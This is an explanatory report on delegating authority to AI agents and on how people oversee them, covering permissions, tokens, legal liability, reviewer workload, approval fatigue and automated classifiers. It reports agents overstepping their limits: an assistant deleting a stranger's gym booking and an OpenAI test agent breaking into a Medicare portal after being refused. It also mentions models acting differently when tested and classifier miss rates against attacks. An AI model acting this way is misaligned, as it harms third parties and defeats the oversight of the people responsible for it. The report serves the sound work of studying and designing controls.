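This measure shows how hard a task can become before the agent starts to fail, which helps people decide what to delegate. It doesn't show what people let the agent do, since an agent that completes 90% of the hardest steps may still have to ask for permission before each one.

Records of real use come closer to that. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase didn't jump when new models came out, but was steady, which suggests that users' habits were changing as well as the models. Anthropic also concluded that people were giving its models less independence than the models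 could handle. But time spent working alone is a poor measure for comparing different machines, because a thermostat works alone for years and a slow agent would score higher than a fast one that did the same job.

A third possibility is to count the points at which a system must stop for a person. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents for chemistry, proposes a rate of human intervention:

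intervention rate = mandatory approvals ÷ consequential decisions

If an agent makes 40 consequential decisions in a job and needs approval for four of them, the rate is 0.1. If a stricter reviewer counts only eight of the decisions as consequential, including those four, the rate for the same job is 0.5. A careful review and a reflexive click also count the same in the formula. A router never needs approval for a route, so it scores zero, which is the highest level of autonomy on this measure.

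Outsiders can also study how developers build or describe their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents and includes autonomy and control among its six categories. Reading an agent's code takes few resources and can't cause an accident. Feng and colleagues accept it as a preliminary check but argue that it doesn't show how the agent and its user interact.

One proposed way to measure an agent's autonomy is an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it gets Level 5. If it falls short, it tries again with a user who only gives approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it reaches that rate. For example, if the target is 80% and the agent manages 60% alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with advice, it gets Level 3.

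This test fits badly with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability. If the developer installed a better model that reached 80% alone, the agent would rise to Level 5, even though the developer had not changed when it consults its user. An issuer that relied on the test could certify an agent at Level 5 because it can manage without help, even though its developer built it to stop and ask.

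## How authority is delegated to an AI agent

A principal delegates to an AI agent by giving it a task and the authority to carry it out. Whatever the agent's level of autonomy, this delegation determines whom it works for and what it may do in that person's name.

Suppose a manager has an AI agent arrange a trip so that an employee can attend a meeting in Denver at 10 a.m. on Friday. The agent has a budget of $900 and may buy from two airlines and one hotel chain. Every booking must be refundable, and the agent's permission expires at midnight on Thursday. The agent pays through a payment service, using credentials, which are digital proof of its identity and permissions.

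| Part of the delegation | What the manager decides | What holds the agent to it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The employee reaches the meeting on time | The instructions, which the model interprets |
| Authority | The agent may buy travel in the company's name | The payment service, which accepts the agent's credentials |
| Limits | $900, three suppliers, refundable bookings only | The payment service for the amount and the suppliers, the instructions for the refund rule |
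| Duty to report | A receipt for each purchase, and a question if the rules don't settle something | The payment service for receipts, the model's own judgement for questions |
| Right to revoke | Permission ends on Thursday night, or earlier if the manager cancels it | The payment service, which then declines purchases |

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, argues that delegation involves assigning responsibility and authority as well as dividing a job into pieces. It would grant less authority for actions that people can't undo. For example, an agent might be free to draft an email but need permission to send it.

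### Why instructions are always incomplete

Economists have studied the principal-agent problem for decades. It arises when one person, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, who has different interests and whom the principal can't fully observe. For example, an estate agent may prefer a quick sale to a high price. According to Tomašev and colleagues, most of today's AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda of this kind, although they cite experiments in which models behaved differently when they detected a test. But an AI agent with no interests of its own can still miss the principal's purpose if its developers trained it on an imperfect measure of success.

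Nearly all contracts between people are incomplete, meaning that they leave some situations open. Nobody can foresee every event, and writing rules for thousands of unlikely ones would take longer than doing the delegated task. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that what matters then is who has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. If the contract for a rented van doesn't mention repainting it, the van's owner decides. When an AI agent's instructions leave something open, the model decides by default, because it is running at the time and the manager who delegated the task may be asleep.

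Network operators avoid this problem because they configure routers with explicit rules instead of giving them requests to interpret. Staff may load a faulty policy, as Cloudflare's did in Miami, but the router still has a rule for every route it receives.

### A cancelled flight

On Monday the travel agent books a flight for $520 and a hotel for $300, which leaves $80. At 10 p.m. on Thursday, the airline cancels the flight. It owes the company $520, but the refund will take a week. The agent finds three alternatives, all refundable:

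- The other permitted airline has a seat for $560 on an early flight.
- A coach company that isn't on the list has an overnight ticket for $75.
- The first airline has a seat for $78 on a flight that lands on Friday evening.

Whether the early flight is within budget depends on whether the manager's $900 limit applies to total charges or the final cost. The charges would total $1,380, but the trip would cost $860 after the refund. The manager probably cares about the final cost, but the payment service counts charges and would decline the purchase. The coach is cheap and arrives in time, but the agent doesn't know whether the manager limited the suppliers to get a discount or because of the company's insurance. The evening flight complies with every written rule but wouldn't serve the purpose of the trip.

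The agent should therefore escalate, or pass the decision to a person. The manager has two hours to answer before the permission expires. If the manager does not answer in time, the company's money is safe, but the employee misses the meeting.

The manager could have prevented this by naming a second person for the agent to ask. A limit of $1,500 would also have worked, but it would have let the agent spend that much on an ordinary trip. Every such precaution takes time, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that the overhead of delegating a simple task carefully can exceed the task's value. For high-stakes work, a human employee may be cheaper than an agent once the cost of monitoring the agent is included.

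### Instructions and permissions

The manager could give the agent a credit card number and tell it to stay within budget. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) consider this arrangement insecure because it depends on the model behaving as expected. They would have the agent buy through booking services that store the card details and use ordinary software to enforce a spending limit. The limit then applies even if a malicious web page has tricked the model into ignoring its instructions.

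An executive at the finance software company Basware writes in TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy* that "instructions are not a control". An agent that processes invoices may need to read a supplier's record, but it shouldn't have permission to change the supplier's bank details. Basware sells software for this kind of work, but the UK AI Security Institute's replays support the claim. An explicit ban reduced Mythos 5's attacks but didn't end them, whereas an agent without internet access can't reach a stranger's project.

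South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as files, accounts and websites, from limits on tasks. Permissions work better for resources, because people can list them and software can check each request against the list. Tasks are harder to define in advance. The refund rule falls between the two, because the payment service can check the price and the seller but not the conditions of the ticket. Unless the seller labels refundable fares in a way that software can read, the company has to rely on the model to follow the rule.

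South and colleagues suggest using a model to turn plain-language instructions into machine-readable rules. For example, a user might write that an agent may work on files about one project but must not open financial folders. The model lists the folders concerned, and the user corrects and approves the list before ordinary software enforces it. They acknowledge that the translation can be wrong, and that a person reviewing a long list may overlook a subtle error. An agent can also ask for approval whenever an action falls outside the rules. But users who get too many requests tend to approve them without reading, and some products, including Claude Code, now offer automated approval.

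### Authenticated delegation step by step

If the manager lent the agent a password, the airline couldn't tell the two apart, and the agent could do anything the manager can do on that account. Authenticated delegation gives the agent credentials of its own, which lead back to the manager. South and colleagues base their version on two widely used internet standards. OAuth 2.0 lets people give one online service limited access to another, so that a calendar app can read an itinerary from an airline, for example. OpenID Connect adds proof of who the user is. For the Denver trip, the process would go roughly like this:

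1. The manager logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed token (a small digital document) confirming the manager's identity.
2. The manager registers the agent with the same provider. The agent gets a token with its own identifier and, if the developer supplies them, its capabilities and known limitations.
3. The manager signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how to check whether the manager has revoked it.
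4. The agent presents its tokens to the airline's booking service, which checks the signatures, the expiry date and the permitted actions before it accepts a purchase.
5. The booking service records the purchase together with the tokens. If somebody disputes the purchase later, the record leads from the ticket to the agent and from the agent to the manager.

Such a record helps with tracing, though it can't show that the manager understood what the agent would do.

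The tokens help only where the other party checks them, as with RPKI's signed records for internet routes. South and colleagues also warn that an identity provider could track a user's agents across many services, and that users may have to authorise an agent separately with each supplier.

The World Wide Web Consortium's Verifiable Credentials standard is an alternative that doesn't require a central provider. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) uses it to separate ownership from delegation. Ownership links an agent to the person responsible for it, while delegation gives the agent certain permissions for a fixed period. The owner can revoke the permissions early if the agent misbehaves, and remains responsible for the agent after they expire.

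Researchers are also working on limits that depend on what an agent has already done. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a history of each session and a running budget. It can reject an action that is acceptable alone but prohibited in combination with earlier ones. In July 2026, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that sets standards for telephone networks, started an initiative on international standards for AI agents, according to the news agency Anadolu.

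### Agents that instruct other agents

The travel agent might pass the hotel booking to a specialist agent, which might use a third agent to compare prices. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent pass on only the permissions the smaller task requires. The travel agent could let the hotel agent spend up to $300 with one hotel chain. If the hotel agent tried to authorise the third agent to spend $400, the payment service would reject the request. According to the access-control survey, cryptography can prevent permissions from growing as agents pass them on.

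The purpose of a task is harder to preserve. Suppose the manager asks for a hotel within walking distance of the meeting because the employee is on crutches. The travel agent shortens this to "a hotel near the meeting, under $300", and the hotel agent, acting within its permissions, picks one a mile and a half away.

Management researchers use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of orders that a subordinate follows without questioning them. Tomašev and colleagues think that AI agents have a broad one, since they generally comply with any request that doesn't break a clear rule. Small misunderstandings can then spread through a long chain of agents, with each acting as what they call "an unthinking router". A network router can forward packets without judging them because the destination address normally stays the same along the way, whereas an instruction may change if agents paraphrase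 it at every step.

South and colleagues propose that the second agent reply with its own precise version of the limits before it starts. For a request about financial data, it might reply that it will read only two named columns of one dataset. The user or the first agent then approves this version. But if the first agent left the crutches out of the instructions, only the user can notice the omission.

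Revoking permission is also more complicated in a chain. The survey describes VERA, a method that keeps a map of who has authorised whom. If the manager cancels the travel agent's permission, a hotel agent that also works for the sales department keeps its access through that department. Without this map, the company might cut off an agent that others still need, or leave one running that nobody authorises any more.

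Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent answer for the work it passes on. The hotel agent would be accountable to the travel agent for the price comparison, and the travel agent would be accountable to the manager for everything. Since the manager can't inspect every agent in a long chain, they suggest "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the manager for new authority. In practice, a company would have to accept the liability, because software has no money to pay damages. The proposal also relies on certified monitors and reputation records, and Tomašev and colleagues have not tested it in an experiment.

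### A gym booking and a government portal

In August 2026, Australian media reported that a man's AI assistant had removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. The man was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with an Anthropic model. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent had already booked him into classes months beyond the gym's normal limit. It removed the other customer when he wanted a better place on the waiting list for another class. In a notice about the case, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, states that the user hadn't explicitly approved the removal and that the agent couldn't reverse it (ASD, 2026).

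Axios reports that the man asked the agent to move him up the list, while IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that he asked whether he could move up. If IBTimes UK is right, the agent treated a question as an order. IBTimes UK also reports that he took first place, but Bonk (2026), in *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, reports that he moved from fourth to third. Bonk's version is more plausible, since removing one person moves everyone behind them up by one.

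Bonk asks whether users now have to spell out everything an agent must not do. In this case they shouldn't have to, because the man had no right to cancel a stranger's place and so couldn't delegate that right to an agent. Most people would expect a human assistant to understand this. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Anadolu that the case was a perfect example of AI doing what a person wants in a way the person didn't want. He also gave a more serious hypothetical example, in which an agent hacks an airline's database because the flight is full.

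The other agent belonged to OpenAI, which was testing it internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents released in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, the agent was researching medical spending and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

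Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". OpenAI said its models took actions the company had not intended, and that it found no evidence of access to patient records. The information involved included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

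Reporting was slow. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. The company notified the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, almost 12 weeks after the break-in, by emailing a mailbox for public tips. The agency's staff first saw the email a day and a half later.

### Who answers in law

When a person acts for someone else, the law of agency determines who is responsible. The person being represented, called the principal, is bound by what the agent had permission to do. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, the principal can also be bound by what an outsider reasonably believed the agent was permitted to do. If the travel agent spent $1,380, the airline might argue that it had no reason to suspect a limit of $900. A delegation token would weaken that argument because the airline would have seen the limit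 before accepting the purchase.

South and colleagues say it is still uncertain how these doctrines will apply to AI agents. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to pay for the damage, but an AI agent can't, so a person or company has to bear the loss.

The best-known decision so far is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and ordered the company to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. South and colleagues take this as a sign that companies may be liable for their AI agents' actions. The ruling is limited support for that view because it doesn't bind other courts and the chatbot only gave information.

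California has since barred a similar defence by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute other points, such as whether the harm was foreseeable.

An older model law on electronic transactions, adopted by 49 US states, recognises that automated systems can play a part in making agreements. It can also release a person from a mistake they made while dealing with an automated seller, if the seller offered no way to correct it. This rule covers the person's own mistakes, so a manager whose agent misunderstood the budget would probably find it harder to rely on.

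Criminal liability often depends on what a person knew. According to IBTimes UK, the three Australian computer offences that might fit the gym case all require proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised. The man had only asked about a gym class, and no charges had been reported. The OpenAI case raised the same difficulty. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that suggested an offence of failing to prevent such conduct. Such offences usually depend on whether a company took reasonable precautions, so prosecutors wouldn't need to prove that anyone knew about the break-in.

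The Australian government plans to create an AI regulator and require companies to report incidents, but it won't introduce the legislation until 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report break-ins by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone.

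## How people review the actions of many agents

A company that is responsible for its agents' actions needs a way to check those actions. Telephone companies never had to check individual calls, because engineers could test a routing rule and then rely on it for every call it covered. An AI agent makes a new decision for each tool call, so a person who approves one learns little about the next. One person can approve everything a single agent does, but a company with a thousand agents has to choose which actions people will review, and whether they review them before or after the agents act.

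### How many reviewers a company needs

The number of people who have to be reviewing at any moment is:

reviewers needed = agents × actions per hour × share reviewed × seconds per review ÷ 3,600

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 60 actions an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to judge an action. Reviewing every action then takes 500 people working at once (1,000 × 60 × 30 ÷ 3,600). If the agents run day and night and each reviewer works 40 hours a week, the company has to employ 2,100 reviewers. Reviewing 1% of the actions takes 5 people at once, or 21 employees. These figures are low because reviewers take breaks and the work doesn't arrive evenly.

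Reviewing a smaller share of the agents' actions would save the company more work than slowing the agents down or hurrying the reviewers. The usual methods differ mainly in how they choose which actions to review.

| Method | When a person sees an action | Reviewers needed at once |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Before it happens | 500 |
| Review of exceptions | Before it happens, if it meets a stated condition | 4 |
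| Sampling | Afterwards, for 1% of actions chosen at random | 5 |
| Live monitoring | While the agent works | 50, if one person can follow 20 agents |
| Automated review | Only if a program raises an alarm | About 2, if people check every alarm |

The figure for exceptions assumes that people approve only irreversible actions and that these make up 0.8% of the total, Anthropic's February 2026 estimate for agents that use its models. Twenty agents per person is a guess. At four per person, the company would need 250 people to watch its agents. Many of OpenAI's researchers run four or more at busy times.

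Sampling shows how often agents go wrong, including in ways nobody thought to write a rule about. It can't prevent harm, because the reviewer sees the action after it has happened, and it is slow to find rare mistakes. If, for example, 1 action in 10,000 were harmful, the company's agents would take 6 harmful actions an hour, and a 1% sample would include one about every 17 hours.

Reviewing exceptions works well when software can recognise them, such as invoices above a set amount. It is harder when the exceptions are "risky" actions. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by hand and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two careful people could therefore draw up quite different lists of actions that need approval.

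People who monitor agents live can correct them early. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems in which agents performed better with a person taking part than alone. Finding a mistake in a long record of work is the hard part. Developers also try to reduce the number of mistakes they will have to find. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits in advance and planned the work with the agent, besides watching agents and reviewing their results.

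Companies can combine these methods. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that people approve the system as a whole, monitor it in use, and decide individual cases only above a certain value or where vulnerable people are affected. It overstates the difficulty of approving each action during an agent's long task when it calls this impossible by construction. Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default until August 2026, and they could do it, though there is good evidence that they did it badly.

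### What Anthropic's usage study measured

Anthropic's February study used two kinds of records. The Claude Code records cover whole sessions, but only for one product, which people use mostly for programming. The study also used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public interface for developers. This sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic couldn't see what came before or after each call. Because of privacy limits, the company had its Claude model classify the records instead of having staff read them.

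In the sample of tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The 73% is an upper limit, because Anthropic's check of the classifications found that Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none, but was nearly always right when it said no person was involved. A human in the loop also didn't necessarily approve the action. Agents that make many calls count for more in the sample than agents that make few.

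In the example, the 0.8% comes to 480 irreversible actions an hour. Customers may have had reviewers whom Anthropic couldn't see, and some of the riskiest actions were probably tests.

In the Claude Code records cited earlier, experienced users approved more automatically but also interrupted more often. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Much of this is ordinary help with the work, so a high interruption rate is weak evidence that users were watching for dangerous actions.

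On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. A person doesn't have to watch an agent constantly if it asks at the right moments, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not.

Anthropic sees a shift from approval to monitoring in these records, so it advises governments not to require approval of every action. It has a commercial interest in that advice. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an October study of software practitioners, suggests a less flattering explanation: people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work. One interviewee refused several requests, watched the agent try another approach, and couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

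Later figures somewhat support the less flattering reading. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. A separate Anthropic report, based on about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, which is ample time for habits to form.

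### Why people approve harmful actions

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To find out how people respond to a harmful command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved.

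Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A reviewer who judges an action every 30 seconds reaches the fiftieth in 25 minutes. With 6 harmful actions an hour, the company's 500 reviewers would together catch roughly one every three hours if they did as badly as the testers late in a session.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting a real project would probably do better. Anthropic was also about to replace manual approval with its own product. But neither fact easily explains the drop over the session, which fits the argument in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that attention is limited and routine requests use it up. A company that asks its reviewers to check more actions may therefore catch fewer dangerous ones.

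Approval prompts often give users too little information to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect clear (some cases involved both). For example, a command to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

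Users are far more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, whereas plans and previews of changes carry much more information. This may explain part of the gap. Plans are also partly a matter of taste, so some rejections probably concern style rather than safety.

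Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people supervise an agent better if they decide in advance what it may do. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group was asked to approve each action, and another relied on a model to review them. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences, such as spending money or deleting something.

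The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved every action and 14.5 points less than the model. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the system still prompted them for most decisions. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules.

Having people approve every action worked slightly better than review by a model in this experiment, but far worse in Anthropic's test. This may be because Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts about everyday matters, each describing the action, while Anthropic's testers saw a stream of computer commands. People may be reasonably good at reviewing a short list of requests they understand, but the formula's 500 reviewers would never get such a list.

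### How automated review works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the replacement for manual approval. By the company's count at that time, users accepted 93% of prompts. In auto mode, a classifier takes over most of the approving:

1. The agent can read files, search, and edit files inside the project folder without a check. Users can review and undo those edits later.
2. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't talk it into a bad decision, and text planted on a web page doesn't reach it.
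3. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, a second stage reasons through the case before deciding.
4. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision passes to a person.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Adding the second stage reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised the share of missed overreaching actions to 17%.

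In the running example, the company's agents take 60,000 actions an hour. At the assumed rate of 1 harmful action in 10,000, the classifier's results would look like this:

| | Actions per hour | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 6 | About 5 | About 1 |
| Ordinary | 59,994 | About 240 | About 59,754 |

Only about 1 blocked action in 49 would be harmful. By the formula, about two reviewers could check all 245 blocks, but nearly every alarm they saw would be false, which teaches reviewers to dismiss alarms without checking them. Claude Code avoids this by sending most blocks back to the agent. With only the first stage, there would be about 5,100 false alarms an hour.

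The estimate of one missed action an hour, or 24 a day, is rough. Nobody measured the rate of 1 in 10,000, and the result from 52 cases is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it, so they exclude harm that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The travel agent with the $900 budget faced the same difficulty, because a short instruction leaves unclear how much the user has permitted. Anthropic has tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change so far has done more harm than good.

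Auto mode blocked far more of the planted commands than people did. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. The testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed, so requiring their approval as well would have taken a great deal of human effort and raised the total only to 943.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. In a separate test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 12% of attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

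Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also concedes that auto mode's classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually reads every command.

When many companies use the same classifier for automated review, a request that fools it at one company will probably fool it at the others.

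### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's advice and discount evidence against it. A person may follow a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. An approval prompt can lead to the first mistake, because the agent's proposal is in effect a recommendation to go ahead.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled material with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion attributed to AI if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Refusing an agent's action also takes more effort than approving it, because approving takes one click while refusing means working out what the agent should do instead.

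The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks and asked them questions in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. In all four studies that didn't find the bias, experts did work that matched their jobs. Three other studies of experts doing realistic tasks did find the bias, but it was much weaker.

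This is another reason to treat 13.6% as a low estimate of what an engineer would catch in a familiar system. It applies less to a company that hires hundreds of people to approve actions in projects they have never seen, because those reviewers would be more like the online workers than the experts.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Rules that require human review can make matters worse if the review doesn't work. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms, such as those that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Green finds that people can't reliably provide the oversight that the policies require. Police in London, for instance, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms, typically in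 harmful ways, such as detaining people the algorithm had recommended releasing.

Green draws a second criticism from this, that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court worried about errors and bias in a risk score called COMPAS, but allowed judges to use it in sentencing because they could still disagree with it. Green argues that the court should have examined the score more closely and forbidden its use if it wasn't good enough.

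Oversight rules also shift blame from the agency's leaders and the supplier, who choose the system, to the person who approved its output. If an agent deleted a customer's records, the reviewer would appear responsible, even with only 30 seconds and one line of code to judge the action by.

Green proposes overseeing the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that any proposed human review works, and the public would have to be able to examine and approve the justification.

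One reply is that Green's evidence is more mixed than the conclusion suggests. The survey of explainable AI studies suggests that experts do better on their own tasks, and Green cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Another reply is that Green's argument is only about human judgement at the moment of a particular decision. Developers can also run the code an agent writes, compare it with the old version and undo the change, which a judge can't do with a prediction about a defendant.

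Regulators could also keep the oversight requirement and test whether companies meet it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers this option for European law. Such testing answers Green's criticism only if it measures results. A company can easily prove that it employs reviewers and has a stop button, but planting dangerous actions and counting how many the reviewers catch would be far more informative. Anthropic's experiment did this, though the company tested its own product and no public body had to approve the results.

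### When the requests arrive together

The load formula uses an average, which is misleading if many machines need help for the same reason. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo gives its account in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. A car may also send remote staff a request to confirm its choice, a precaution from the early days of the service. On the Saturday of the power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the number of requests rose sharply. Staff fell behind, and some cars waited for an answer in streets that were already jammed. As the power cut went on, Waymo paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in batches.

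Waymo gave no figures for its staff, the requests or the delays, but a hypothetical example shows how quickly a queue can form. Five people who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 600 requests an hour, which may be plenty on a normal day. If 500 cars send requests in the same minute, the last one waits 50 minutes. AT&T's network had a similar problem in 2024, when all the disconnected phones tried to register at once.

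Outsiders added details missing from Waymo's account. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so the connection to remote staff may have been part of the problem. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the taxis were blocking others, so staff who treat each car as a separate case may free them in the wrong order.

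Waymo's main technical response was to reduce the need for human help. It is giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This is a sensible way to shorten the queue of requests for help, and the cars had evidently handled thousands of dark signals already. Waymo is also revising its emergency plans and says it is refining its confirmation procedures to match the present scale of its service.

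A company with many AI agents should expect the same kind of surge. If a shared service fails, or a new version of the model makes agents defer to people more often, hundreds of them may ask for approval within minutes. Waiting may be harmless for an agent drafting a report, but it is more serious for one that is halfway through moving a customer's data.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight, but only for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring or border control, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while one that fixes bugs in a shop's website would not.

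Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page with the current wording, sets out what the people in charge must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
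- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it in a way that leaves it in a safe state

The measures have to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context. Article 14 doesn't specify what share of actions people must review or what share of errors they must catch. A company might therefore comply by having a few people monitor an agent in one setting, but need people to approve individual decisions in another.

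The rule is stricter when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which doubles the workload in the load formula. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system also has a duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer who has no time to read the requests arguably lacks that support.

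The duty to keep people aware of automation bias is probably the weakest part of the AI Act's human oversight requirements. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and discusses how hard the duty will be to enforce. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's output. If that holds for AI agents, warning reviewers about the bias will help less than sending them fewer and clearer requests.

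None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The regulation left the wording of Article 14 unchanged, but the Commission can limit the article's application to some products if other EU law protects people at least as well. It has until August 2027 to specify which products.

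Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If public authorities are meant to use them, providers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

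## How failures spread and how systems are stopped

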